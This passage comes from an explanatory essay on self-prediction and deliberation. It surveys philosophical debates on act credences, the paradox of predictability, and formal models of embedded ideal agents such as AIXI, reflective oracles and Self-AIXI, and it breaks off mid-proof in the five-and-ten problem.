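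Levi thinks this wouldn't be contradictory but would make a theory of rational choice useless, because the theory could never rule anything out. His argument resembles the economists' argument that only one option remains for an agent with perfect knowledge. They conclude that such an agent doesn't choose, whereas Levi concludes that we shouldn't give a choosing agent probabilities for its options.

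### What bets can measure

Rabinowicz objects that Levi has priced the combination of buying the bet and taking Route A, not the bet alone. You may be willing to do both without being willing to buy the bet on its own. Similarly, a driver behind a slow car may want to change lanes and accelerate, but wouldn't want to accelerate without being sure of also changing lanes. If you have any doubt that you will take Route A, a bet that costs $1 and returns $1 if you do is a bad one.

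Levi replies that the traveller has no reason for such doubt. If buying the bet and taking Route A is one of its options, it can be sure that it would do both if it chose to. A traveller that could only buy or refuse the bet, and then had to wait and see which route it took, could have a probability for Route A, but it wouldn't be deliberating about which route to take.

Rabinowicz accepts that we can't use ordinary bets to measure the probabilities of acts we are choosing between. But he concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates, rather than that these probabilities don't exist. This seems the better conclusion, because an offer to bet can also change what we believe about events we don't control. If a stranger offers you a bet on a horse, you may suspect they know something about it and lower your estimate of its chances, so the bet wouldn't measure the estimate you had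 before the offer.

He also describes an arrangement that could in principle measure the probability of your drinking tea. You promise to either buy or sell the $1 bet at a set price, and the other person chooses which, but you have no idea what they will choose. Suppose your probability of drinking tea is 0.3. At a price of $0.60, you would lose $0.30 on average if you had to buy the bet and gain $0.30 if you had to sell it. At $0.30, you would break even on average either way. If you judge the offer by the worse of the two cases, you will accept it only at $0.30, which matches your probability.

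You would also have no new reason to drink tea, since you wouldn't know whether drinking it would win or lose you money. But the slightest hint about which side you would get could give you such a reason. Rabinowicz therefore thinks only that a probability for your own act can have some connection with betting, not that the method would work in practice.

### Whether act credences are useful

Spohn has a simpler argument that act credences play no part in choosing. The traveller compares 30 minutes with 32 and takes the better route, no matter how likely it was to take that route. There is therefore no reason to suppose that a choosing agent has act credences. Levi agrees that they would be useless to a deliberating agent, although it could have them without contradicting itself.

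Joyce accepts part of this. According to Liu and Price, he says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". But he models decision-making as a series of steps. The agent has partly formed intentions, represents them as probabilities for its acts, and revises them as it weighs its reasons. You might be 60% inclined towards tea, think about the taste, and become 80% inclined. Liu and Price argue that Joyce doesn't really disagree with Levi, because the probabilities show how far the agent has got in deciding, and neither philosopher thinks they are reasons for the decision.

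Rabinowicz thinks act credences can be useful in other ways. If an option looks unattractive and you are very unlikely to take it, you can save time by not thinking about it much. This would help a person who has to choose quickly, but not an ideal agent, whose reasoning takes no time or effort. Act credences can also explain why some people keep changing their minds, as in the story about Death in Aleppo or Damascus. Rabinowicz adds that an agent may have formed a probability for its act on good evidence before it began to deliberate. Starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence, so it is unclear why the agent should give up that probability.

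Predictions of later choices can be reasons for acting now. Hieronymi discusses two examples by Stephen White in which Pierre knows a friend's embarrassing secret and is bad at keeping secrets. In the first, Pierre reveals it at once to impress people, because he will probably do so sooner or later anyway. White thinks this is wrong because Pierre is using his own weakness as an opportunity. In the second, Pierre expects to blurt the secret out later, so he reveals it now, when it will do much less damage, and this may be the best he can do. Levi can accept both judgments because Pierre is predicting a later choice, not the one he is making.

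### Gaps in a complete forecast

Under the strong thesis, a system that otherwise gives a probability to everything can't give one to its own choice, or to anything whose probability depends on that choice. Of the traveller's two routes, only Route A ever takes exactly 30 minutes. If the system gives a probability of 0.9 to today's trip taking 30 minutes, it must give a probability of at least 0.9 to taking Route A. So if it can't have a probability for its route, it can't have one for the length of its trip either.

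Hajek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis partly because of gaps like these. He argues that they would be everywhere, since people deliberate all the time, and would cause trouble for the standard theory of probability. In an example that Liu and Price quote, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis were true, he couldn't say how likely she was to worry while he was deciding. Hajek also finds it odd that onlookers could estimate what he will do when he can't, since he has all their evidence and also knows his own mind.

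Liu and Price think such gaps are normal. Suppose a detective was 75% sure that the butler was guilty but has since found new evidence, which she is still thinking through. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she hasn't reached a new figure yet. On this explanation, a gap lasts only as long as the thinking does, so an agent that reasoned instantly wouldn't have one.

They also give a deeper explanation, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by thinking about the weather, not about yourself. Similarly, if someone asks what you are about to do, you answer by thinking about what to do. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks if you will have toast this morning, and also whether you expect to order any. While you are deciding, the two questions are the same. To answer the second as an observer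 would, you would have to treat your decision as something that happens to you. This applies however fast you think, so it would also apply to an ideal agent.

One might object that you could carry a phone that predicts your breakfast order while you are still thinking. Liu and Price answer that the phone isn't part of you in the relevant sense, because it takes no responsibility for your decision. They accept that somebody could use "agent" more broadly to cover the person and the phone together, and that this larger agent could predict its own choice while making it. The same question arises for a computer with one program for choosing and another for predicting the choice. The thesis may be true if only the choosing program counts as the agent, but it is false if the whole computer does.

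Much of the dispute therefore depends on what people mean by "agent", "deliberation" and "probability". For example, the detective may still remember her old figure of 75%. Hajek's view is easier to defend if that memory counts as a probability, and Levi's is easier if a probability has to guide what she does.

### Models that leave the agent's choice open

The dispute also affects game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists often assume that all players are rational, that they all know this, that they all know that they all know it, and so on. A player who can also work out which moves are rational knows before choosing that they won't make an irrational one. By the weak thesis, the irrational moves were never options for that player.

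Frederic Schick showed a way to avoid this. According to Rabinowicz, Schick argued in 2000 that the theory mostly needs players to believe that the *other* players are rational, that the others believe the same about everyone but themselves, and so on. Each player can then predict the others' choices without assuming anything about his or her own. Itzhak Gilboa also concluded that models of choice shouldn't assume that agents know what they will choose.

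This works well for games in which everyone moves once. In longer games, players often have to predict their own later moves, and Rabinowicz points out that they may need to rely on their own rationality to do so. Levi would allow this, but Schick extended the weak thesis to choices an agent expects to face later. His version is harder to accept, because it would stop people from being certain about tomorrow's decisions when they make plans today.

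The traveller with the table fits Schick's and Gilboa's advice. The table doesn't include how likely the traveller is to take either route, and the traveller doesn't need that number to compare 30 minutes with 32. Spohn and Levi can therefore accept an agent that knows all the possibilities and still deliberates, provided it knows what would follow from each option but not which option it will take. Rabinowicz and Hajek would also let it assign a probability to its own choice, which on their view needn't stop it from choosing.

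If the traveller also knows that it is rational, it can infer from the table that it will take Route A. Levi would say that the traveller can't assume its own rationality while Route B is still an option. Baker needn't object, because the traveller bases its prediction on its own conclusion about which route is better. Hieronymi would see nothing wrong even if the traveller had made the prediction another way, as long as its trip still depended on its decision.

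The traveller's position would be different if its table also gave an objective chance that it will take each route. Baker suggests that being certain of a 70% chance of doing something might prevent deliberation in the same way as being certain of doing it. But the chance may be 70% because of how the traveller is likely to weigh its reasons. If so, the traveller can't leave the matter to chance instead of deliberating, because its deliberation helps determine that chance.

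Act credences matter most when something in the table depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice. On Gallow's theory, for example, whether the pauper with good news from the oracle should buy armour depends on how confident they are that they will buy it. If Spohn and Levi are right, the pauper has no such credence while deciding, so the theory does not determine whether they should buy the armour.

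Levi makes a similar criticism of Newcomb's problem. Suppose you know only that 99% of Satan's predictions of each kind come true. To work out how likely the box is to be full if you take it alone, you also need to know how likely he was to predict that you would. If you put this at 0.5, your probability of taking only the box must be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, so you have assigned a probability to the act you are still deciding about. Levi concludes that such cases aren't proper decision problems. If you instead know directly how likely the box is to be full given each choice, you can compare the options without assigning a probability to your own act.

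## Whether a predictor can foresee a world that contains it

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, that knew every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. He thought it could work out the whole future. The demon would know everything that will happen, including its own choices, by calculating it rather than consulting an oracle. But if the demon is a computer or a person, it is part of the universe it predicts, and what happens may depend on what it announces.

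Philosophers who discuss this problem usually assume determinism, because even a perfect demon could know only the probabilities of any events that happen by chance.

### A device that does the opposite

Suppose a box has a red lamp and a blue lamp, and exactly one of them will light at noon. At 11:59 a predictor has to announce which one by pressing a red or a blue button. A circuit in the box lights the blue lamp if the predictor presses red, and the red lamp if it presses blue. Even if the predictor knows the wiring, the laws of physics and the position of every atom, its announcement will be wrong. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a box like this, following an example by the philosopher Richard Holton.

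Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to a few steps:

1. The predictor announces P, which is either 0 or 1.
2. The device later does A, which is also 0 or 1. The announcement is correct only if P = A.
3. The device receives the announcement, and its mechanism ensures that A = not-P.
4. So the announcement is correct only if P = not-P, which is impossible.

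The device needs no free will. A short computer program can read a user's guess about whether it will print "true" or "false", then print the other word. The predictor doesn't lack any facts either. Suppose it always presses red when it can't find a correct answer. It then knows that it will press red and that the blue lamp will light, but it can't give that answer with the buttons, because pressing blue would light the red lamp.

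### Scriven and the speed of calculation

The philosopher Michael Scriven published an early version of the paradox in 1965. In his version, the person has the same information as the predictor and can calculate just as well, so they work out the prediction without being told it and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's assumptions about computing may conflict. The predictor and the person each have to work out what the other will calculate. Suppose each needs one second more than the other takes. If the predictor takes 10 seconds, the person needs 11, but then the predictor needs 12. They can't both have enough time to finish, though either one could.

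The statistician I. J. Good also discussed the speed of computation in a 1971 article on free will. Rummens and Cuypers take these replies to mean that whoever calculates faster outsmarts the other. They answer that for any predictor with limited speed, one can describe a faster device. If both were infinitely fast, the prediction would switch between 0 and 1 forever. An infinitely fast predictor could beat a slower device, but only by waiting until the device had no time left to react, which would hardly count as predicting. They therefore require the predictor to commit to its prediction at a set time, such as 11:59.

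This answer works for the lamps, because the circuit only has to detect which button the predictor pressed. It works less well for Scriven's version, in which the person must finish a long calculation before acting. If the predictor's method takes too long for the person to copy, the predictor could still be right.

### Predicting from outside the universe

Rummens and Cuypers attribute the paradox to the predictor being part of the universe it predicts. In a deterministic universe, the initial state and the laws fix both A and the predictor's announcement, P. Requiring P = A therefore adds a condition that the two fixed values may not meet. An observer outside the universe avoids this problem because its prediction, P*, isn't an event in that universe and can match A whatever A is.

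In the lamp example, the outside observer sees that the predictor will press red and correctly predicts that the blue lamp will light. Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven overlooked this possibility. The facts imply what the person will do, even if nobody inside the universe can announce it without making the prediction false.

According to Takács, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers objects that putting the predictor outside the universe doesn't solve the problem. If the predictor uses a definite method, a device inside the universe might run the same method and do the opposite of the result, without any contact between the two. Gijsbers traces the paradox to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could use it to build a second program that tested itself and did the opposite,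 running forever if the result was that it would stop, and stopping otherwise.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, replies that the halting problem is about what a program will do in unlimited time, whereas the paradox is about an event at a known time. We can find out what a program will be doing after a million steps by running it that long. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but considers it artificial, and points out that other examples of the paradox involve no undecidable question. He adds that if the outside observer changed its method, the device couldn't respond because it would never find out about the change. But he admits that nobody has made clear what powers an outside observer has, and that this may be a good reason to drop the idea of one.

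### What the paradox rules out

Whether a revealed prediction can be true depends on how the device responds to it:

| Device | Lamp that lights after "red" | Lamp that lights after "blue" | True announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Blue | Red | None |
| Obedient | Red | Blue | Both |
| Indifferent | Red | Red | "Red" |

The paradox therefore rules out a true prediction only when it is revealed to a contrary system, one that acts to make the prediction false, and that system has time to react. Whether a system is contrary can depend on the prediction. A traveller who wants a short trip will act to make a forecast of 60 minutes false, but may go along with a forecast of 20 minutes.

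A secret prediction can also be true. If the box lights the red lamp whenever nobody presses a button, the predictor can know this and say nothing. But Rummens warns that acting on a secret prediction may reveal it. For example, if a shopkeeper orders more umbrellas because she has foreseen a rush of customers, her customers may guess what she expects.

Many predictions have little effect on what they predict. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, the computer that calculates Jupiter's orbit exerts a gravitational pull on the planet, but one far too weak to matter. They think that when a prediction does affect what it predicts, there will usually be no correct prediction to make. This seems too pessimistic when people respond gradually. Suppose 900 cars would cross a bridge if there were no traffic forecast, and a forecast puts off one driver for every two cars it predicts. A forecast of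 600 puts off 300 drivers, so 600 cars cross and the forecast is correct. The contrary box has no such middle value because it can only light one lamp or the other.

The paradox stops the predictor from making a true announcement, but the predictor can still choose well. It knows that pressing red would light the blue lamp and that pressing blue would light the red one, so it has conditional foreknowledge of both options. If it wants the red lamp to light, it should press blue.

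Syrakos argues that the paradox shows nothing about determinism. In his example, a row of dominoes is about to fall, and a heavy block can go in either of two slots. In one slot it holds up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. Someone must predict what the last domino will do, but has to announce "it will fall" by putting the block in the first slot and "it will stand" by putting it in the second. This amounts to an instruction to make the domino fall while the block holds it up, or stand while nothing does, which is impossible because the laws of physics are reliable. In an open review of the paper, Jonathan Edwards writes that its conclusion looks correct.

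Ismael (2016) suggests in *The Paradox of Predictability* that we are free in a practical sense, even in a deterministic world, because we can act against whatever anyone tells us we will do. Rummens and Cuypers also think this ability may matter, but they deny that being unpredictable is the same as being free, since a simple machine can defy predictions too.

### Wolpert's limits on inference

Prediction has limits even without an unusual device like the contrary box. Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that every predictor inside the universe cannot answer some question. His proof also covers observing and remembering. An *inference device* has a set-up, which includes its data and the question to be answered, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Does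 it have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe that contains that set-up.

No device can infer whether its own answer will be "no", because to be right it would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". The same question can look like an ordinary one about the future. Suppose we take all the states of the universe in which a computer's screen shows "yes" at noon, and use the laws of physics to work out which states they lead to by one o'clock. At noon, the computer must say whether the universe will be in a state outside that second set at one o'clock. If the laws never turn two different states into the same one, the true answer is "yes" exactly when the computer says "no".

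This result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum physics or limited computing power. It would hold even if somebody typed the correct answer into the computer beforehand. But it does assume that the computer gives a yes-or-no answer and that the answer is guaranteed to be correct. A computer that could leave the screen blank might avoid giving a false answer, but it wouldn't have answered the question.

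Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity with at least two possible values, one can define a device that infers it. So although the theorem implies that every device has some quantity it can't infer, a different device could infer that quantity. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) argues that Laplace couldn't get around this limit by building another demon for the questions his first demon can't answer and an overseer to choose between them, because Laplace and all his demons would together form one larger device, which would also have a quantity it couldn't infer.

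Wolpert's theorem about two devices is easiest to see with two forecasters, Ann and Ben. Ann has to answer "Will Ben say yes?" and Ben has to answer "Will Ann say no?" If Ann says yes and is right, Ben says yes, but then Ben is wrong. If Ann says no and is right, Ben says no, so he wrongly predicts that Ann will say yes. They can't both be right. The theorem assumes that any set-up of one device is compatible with any set-up of the other, so Ann and Ben can be asked these two questions at once. Wolpert suggests thinking of this independence as a kind of free will. On that reading, two agents with free will can't both be sure of predicting each other correctly.

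Two devices that predict each other can still do better than chance. Wolpert scores accuracy so that guessing gets 0 and always being right gets 1. If each device has two equally likely set-ups, chosen independently of the other's, the product of their scores can't exceed 1/4. For example, both devices could score 1/2 by always answering one question about the other correctly and guessing the answer to the opposite question.

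### Predicting oneself

Takács makes the stronger claim that no physical agent can predict its own decisions. The argument develops ideas from the philosopher Karl Popper and the brain scientist Donald MacKay. Suppose Peter's brain works as mechanically as a clock, and a computer uses its present state to work out what he will decide. Peter reads the prediction on a screen, which changes his brain, so the prediction is based on a state that no longer exists. If the computer makes a new prediction and Peter reads that too, his brain changes again. Takács concludes that Peter can never have an up-to-date prediction.

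But a change in Peter's brain needn't change his decision. If he reads that he will order paella, and he likes paella, he may well order it. The computer could also look for a prediction that would still be true after Peter had read it. It would fail only if there were no such prediction, as when Peter is determined to do the opposite of whatever he reads. Takács's argument shows that learning a prediction can make it false, but this doesn't prove that self-prediction is impossible.

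Ehtibar Dzhafarov, who disagrees with Syrakos's main point in another open review, gives an example of such a contrary agent. A demon tries to predict whether he will move in exactly one hour, but ends up in "predictive paralysis" because he knows he can defy any prediction he makes. This is a problem for a demon who cares only about defying his predictions. But a demon who wants to stretch his legs could predict that he will move, and then do so.

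Syrakos also argues that a computer can't predict its own complete state, even if it isn't designed to defy the prediction. Suppose it could calculate twice as fast as events happen. After 5 seconds it would have calculated the full contents of its memory at 10 seconds. But those contents would include a prediction for 20 seconds, which would include one for 40 seconds, and so on, so its memory would have to hold its whole future. Syrakos thinks this is impossible for any computer that isn't idle, because a finite memory can't hold infinite information.

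That last step is doubtful. An undisturbed finite computer has finitely many possible states and must eventually repeat itself, so its future may contain only a finite amount of information. Syrakos's point about speed is more convincing. To predict every step it will take, a computer would normally have to go through those steps, and it can't do so faster than it actually does. However, agents seldom need to predict themselves in this detail. A computer can predict that it will finish a backup by noon without predicting every bit in its memory.

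### Holmes and Moriarty

In a 1935 essay, the economist Oskar Morgenstern used a story about Sherlock Holmes to question whether several people could all have perfect foresight. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train from London to Dover that stops at Canterbury. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and escapes. But if Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have gone to Canterbury, and if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on the train. Morgenstern argued that this chain of reasoning would continue forever unless someone broke it with an arbitrary decision.

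Moriarty wants to be where Holmes is, and Holmes wants to avoid him. As with Ann and Ben, whatever the two men choose, one of them would do better by choosing differently. If each man foresaw the other's choice and acted on it, no pair of choices would be possible.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann gave a solution in which Holmes and Moriarty both choose at random. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, 0 if Holmes escapes at Canterbury, and −50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent through Dover. Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 0.6, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with a probability of 0.6. Neither can then do better on average by changing his plan, even if he knows the other's probabilities. They meet with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Both can therefore know the possibilities,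 but they can't both foresee what the other will do and act on it.

In *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny (2018) instead assumes that in every possible world, all players are rational, know each other's choices, and never choose at random. Game theorists normally ask whether a player could gain by changing only their own choice. Fourny drops this test because, if a player had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it and might have chosen differently too.

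His procedure finds the best result each player can guarantee, eliminates every outcome that gives any player less than that, and repeats with the remaining outcomes. It stops when one or no outcomes are left.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the procedure removes the two outcomes in which somebody gets 0. In the two that remain, the players make the same choice, so cooperating now guarantees 2. The procedure therefore removes mutual defection, and both players cooperate. In the usual analysis both would defect, because a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does.

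One can also apply the procedure to Holmes and Moriarty. Fourny requires players to have a strict preference between any two outcomes, so suppose that both men think capture at Dover would be slightly worse for Holmes than capture at Canterbury. The table ranks the outcomes from 0 to 3, with Moriarty's score first:

| | Holmes gets off at Canterbury | Holmes goes on to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
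| Moriarty goes to Dover | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Moriarty can guarantee 1 by going to Dover, and Holmes can guarantee 1 by getting off at Canterbury. This removes both outcomes in which Holmes goes to Dover, since one of the men gets 0 in each. Moriarty can now guarantee 2 by going to Canterbury, which removes the outcome in which he goes to Dover. He therefore catches Holmes at Canterbury. If both men ranked the two captures the other way round, Moriarty would go to Dover by the same procedure, and Holmes would escape at Canterbury. It is odd that such a small difference in preference decides whether Holmes escapes.

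It is also hard to see why Holmes would get off the train at Canterbury if he knows that Moriarty is waiting there. On Fourny's assumptions, Moriarty wouldn't be waiting there if Holmes were going to stay on. A causal decision theorist would reply that Moriarty is already there and Holmes can't change that, just as a player in Newcomb's problem can't change what is in the box. Fourny's procedure ends Morgenstern's chain of reasoning only for people who accept that if one player had chosen differently, the other would have too.

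Fourny calls his assumption about the players' knowledge "outrageously unrealistic", but adds that they only need to believe that they predict each other perfectly. The assumption also limits their reasoning. To compare their choices, players must consider worlds in which somebody chooses differently, and Fourny's model gives them less logical ability in those worlds. Eventually they reach worlds in which they regard anything as possible. He conjectures that players can't simultaneously know all the facts, see everything that follows from them and be rational in every possible world.

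## Formal models of an ideal agent that must reason about itself

Computer scientists have defined ideal agents precisely enough to prove theorems about them. One well-known example is AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. AIXI can learn about any world that a computer program could generate, and it has unlimited time and memory to reason. But it is defined as separate from the world it learns about. Researchers have since tried to describe ideal agents that are part of their world and have to reason about themselves.

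### AIXI

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the formula by which it chooses its action at step k:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

In words, AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

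- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program q, which describes one possible environment. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and every extra bit halves the weight.
- The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would respond to a given series of actions with a given series of observations and rewards. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Programs that conflict with what AIXI has already seen drop out.
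- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the final step, m.
- Each remaining Σ averages over what AIXI may observe next, and each max picks the action that would then be best.

Suppose a traveller reasons like AIXI but considers only two programs. The bridge on Route B is always open in the first, which is 10 bits long, and always shut in the second, which is 11 bits long. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the traveller gives it a probability of 2/3. The expected time for Route B is then 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 60 = 33.3 minutes. For a single trip, the traveller should take Route A, which takes 30 minutes.

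For two trips on successive days, the traveller should try Route B first. If the bridge is open, it can take Route B again the next day, for a total of 40 minutes; if the bridge is shut, it takes Route A, for a total of 90. The average is 56.7 minutes, compared with 60 for taking Route A twice. The formula accounts for the value of information without a separate rule, because it specifies what to do after each possible observation.

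AIXI is therefore ideal without being omniscient. It knows what every program would output, but not which program produces its world. It also lacks full knowledge of the possibilities, because it bases its probabilities on program length, and they may be far from the true ones.

AIXI's predictions still improve quickly. Suppose a predictor loses one bit when it gives a probability of 1/2 to what happens, two bits when it gives 1/4, and so on. If a 10-bit program produces the world, AIXI will never lose more than 10 bits in total.

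Its actions have no such guarantee, because an agent may think an option too dangerous to try and so never discover that it is safe. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that agents like AIXI can for this reason fail to approach the best behaviour, even after unlimited time. A modification called Thompson sampling avoids the problem. The agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again.

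No computer can run AIXI, and the proof resembles the example of the device that defies predictions. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities that AIXI gives to the next bit it will see. Somebody could then write a second program, say 1,000 bits long, that contains the first and always outputs the bit with the lower AIXI probability. AIXI gives each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first 1,001 of them a combined probability of at most 2^-1001. But AIXI gives the output of any 1,000-bit program a probability of at least 2^-1000. So no program can calculate AIXI's probabilities.

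Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI isn't even *limit-computable*, which means no program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. They also found a limit-computable version whose expected reward can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum.

### A world with another AIXI in it

Every environment that AIXI considers is a program, and no program behaves like AIXI. If two AIXIs played a game, each would therefore face an environment outside the set it considers. The theorems about how well AIXI acts assume that the true environment is in that set, so they wouldn't apply. Its probabilities for different environments might oscillate forever. AIXI would still predict about as well as any program could, which is why Demski and Garrabrant warn against saying that it assumes its world is computable.

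"Embedded Agency" calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exchange actions and observations with the world but are not part of it. One example is Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She can't store a complete model of that world, because she is smaller than it and the model would have to include her, and therefore itself.

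AIXI is an idealisation, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be useful even if nobody could run it. But they want to understand agents that are smaller than their environments, as every real agent is, and they object that AIXI defines intelligence using an agent much larger than its environment.

Adding AIXI to its own list of environments doesn't work either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using an example of two players who each have a list of strategies the other might use. Suppose the first player's best strategy isn't on the second player's list. If we add it, the second player's beliefs change, and its best strategy may change too. That new strategy may be missing from the first player's list, and adding it may in turn change the first player's best strategy. Ending this cycle requires a list that already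 contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on it.

Economists call this the *grain of truth* problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some probability to what the others actually do. For more than twenty years, nobody knew of a large set of strategies for which perfectly rational players could meet this condition.

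### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary computer can't. For example, an oracle could tell a computer whether any given ordinary program will stop. But a computer with this oracle can't always determine whether a program that uses the oracle will stop. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limit for programs that use it.

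In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an oracle that answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a machine will give a certain output with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom to answer at random prevents a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine's own output is more likely than not to be "red", then outputs "blue" if the answer is yes and "red" if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the machine would never output "red", and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output "red". So the oracle answers yes half the time. The machine then outputs "red" with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the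 oracle may give either answer.

The oracle avoids the paradox by providing the correct probability of each output without predicting which one will occur. Agents that share a reflective oracle can therefore know what each other might do, as Holmes and Moriarty do when both choose at random.

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their set contains every strategy that a machine can follow with the help of the oracle and a supply of random bits. It includes all computable strategies, as well as the best strategies for players who are unsure which strategy in the set the others are using. They prove three main results:

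- If the players know the rules of a repeated game, they eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.
- If they don't know the rules, or even that there are other players, they can still learn to respond to each other almost perfectly by using Thompson sampling.
- Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are the strategies that use them. A program can approximate them as closely as one likes, but one never knows how close it has come.

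In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care almost entirely about the current round learn to show each side about half the time. They randomise, though their definition doesn't require it, because the two sides become equally good for them and they let the oracle break the tie.

This result seems to conflict with earlier proofs that no reasonable set of strategies could solve the problem. But one of those proofs assumes that for every random strategy in the set, there is a fixed one that always takes actions the random strategy might well have taken. Wyeth and colleagues' set includes a random strategy with no such counterpart. This strategy works through a list of all machines and, at each step, does the opposite of what the next machine on the list would do.

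The weakest assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. When several answers would be consistent, the oracle gives every player the same one, which coordinates their beliefs before they start to learn. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of one culture or parts of one mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

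AIXI plans its later actions, so when it considers Route B today, it assumes that tomorrow it will take whichever route then looks best. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its later actions from its past behavior, much as it would predict another agent's. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will later behave as predicted.

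The two can choose differently. Take the traveller with two trips ahead, and suppose that it isn't sure it will make the better choice tomorrow, given what it knows by then. The table shows the average total time for both trips:

| Probability of choosing well tomorrow | Route B today | Route A today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 0.75 | 60.8 minutes | 60.8 minutes |
| 0.5 | 65 minutes | 61.7 minutes |

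AIXI always reasons as in the top row, so it tries Route B. Self-AIXI tries Route B only if it is more than 75% sure that it will choose well tomorrow, because learning about the bridge is worth less if it may not use what it learns.

Self-AIXI predicts its own later choices instead of doing a computationally demanding search through future plans. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes people too, since we plan ahead without knowing which plan we will follow. Levi would allow such predictions because they are only about later choices. But the present choice can be evidence about later ones, since an agent that takes Route B today learns something about what kind of agent it is. Wyeth and colleagues correct a formula in the 2023 paper that omits this evidence.

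Results from Catt and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. Catt and colleagues assume that Self-AIXI's own strategy is one of the strategies it considers, but they didn't construct a set of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues did, again using a reflective oracle. Catt and colleagues' argument also needs another technical condition, and nobody has shown that any combination of strategies and environments meets it.

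Meulemans and colleagues remove the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each agent has beliefs about whole *universes* that include it, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. The agent's actions can then be evidence about what other agents will do.

Because the agent favors short programs, it gives much more weight to the other player being its copy than to the other player being any particular unrelated player. Suppose a game takes 100 bits to describe and each player takes 50. A universe with two unrelated players needs about 200 bits. A universe with two copies of one player needs little more than 150, because the program can use the same description twice.

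If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can take its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. Agents that follow evidential decision theory reason this way, so both cooperate and get 2 points each, instead of the 1 they would get if both defected. Agents that follow causal decision theory would still defect.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents give some probability to the true universe, they eventually do nearly the best they can by the standard of their own beliefs. The agents may still misjudge how similar the players are unless further conditions hold. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that some predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents who use that same predictor, which gives an alternative to reflective oracles.

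### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can prove facts about itself may misjudge the options it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants only money. The agent is a program that knows its own code and knows that it will get whatever it takes.

The agent first spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. The statement P, "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0", poses a problem for this procedure, which seems safe because taking $10 pays more.

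1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
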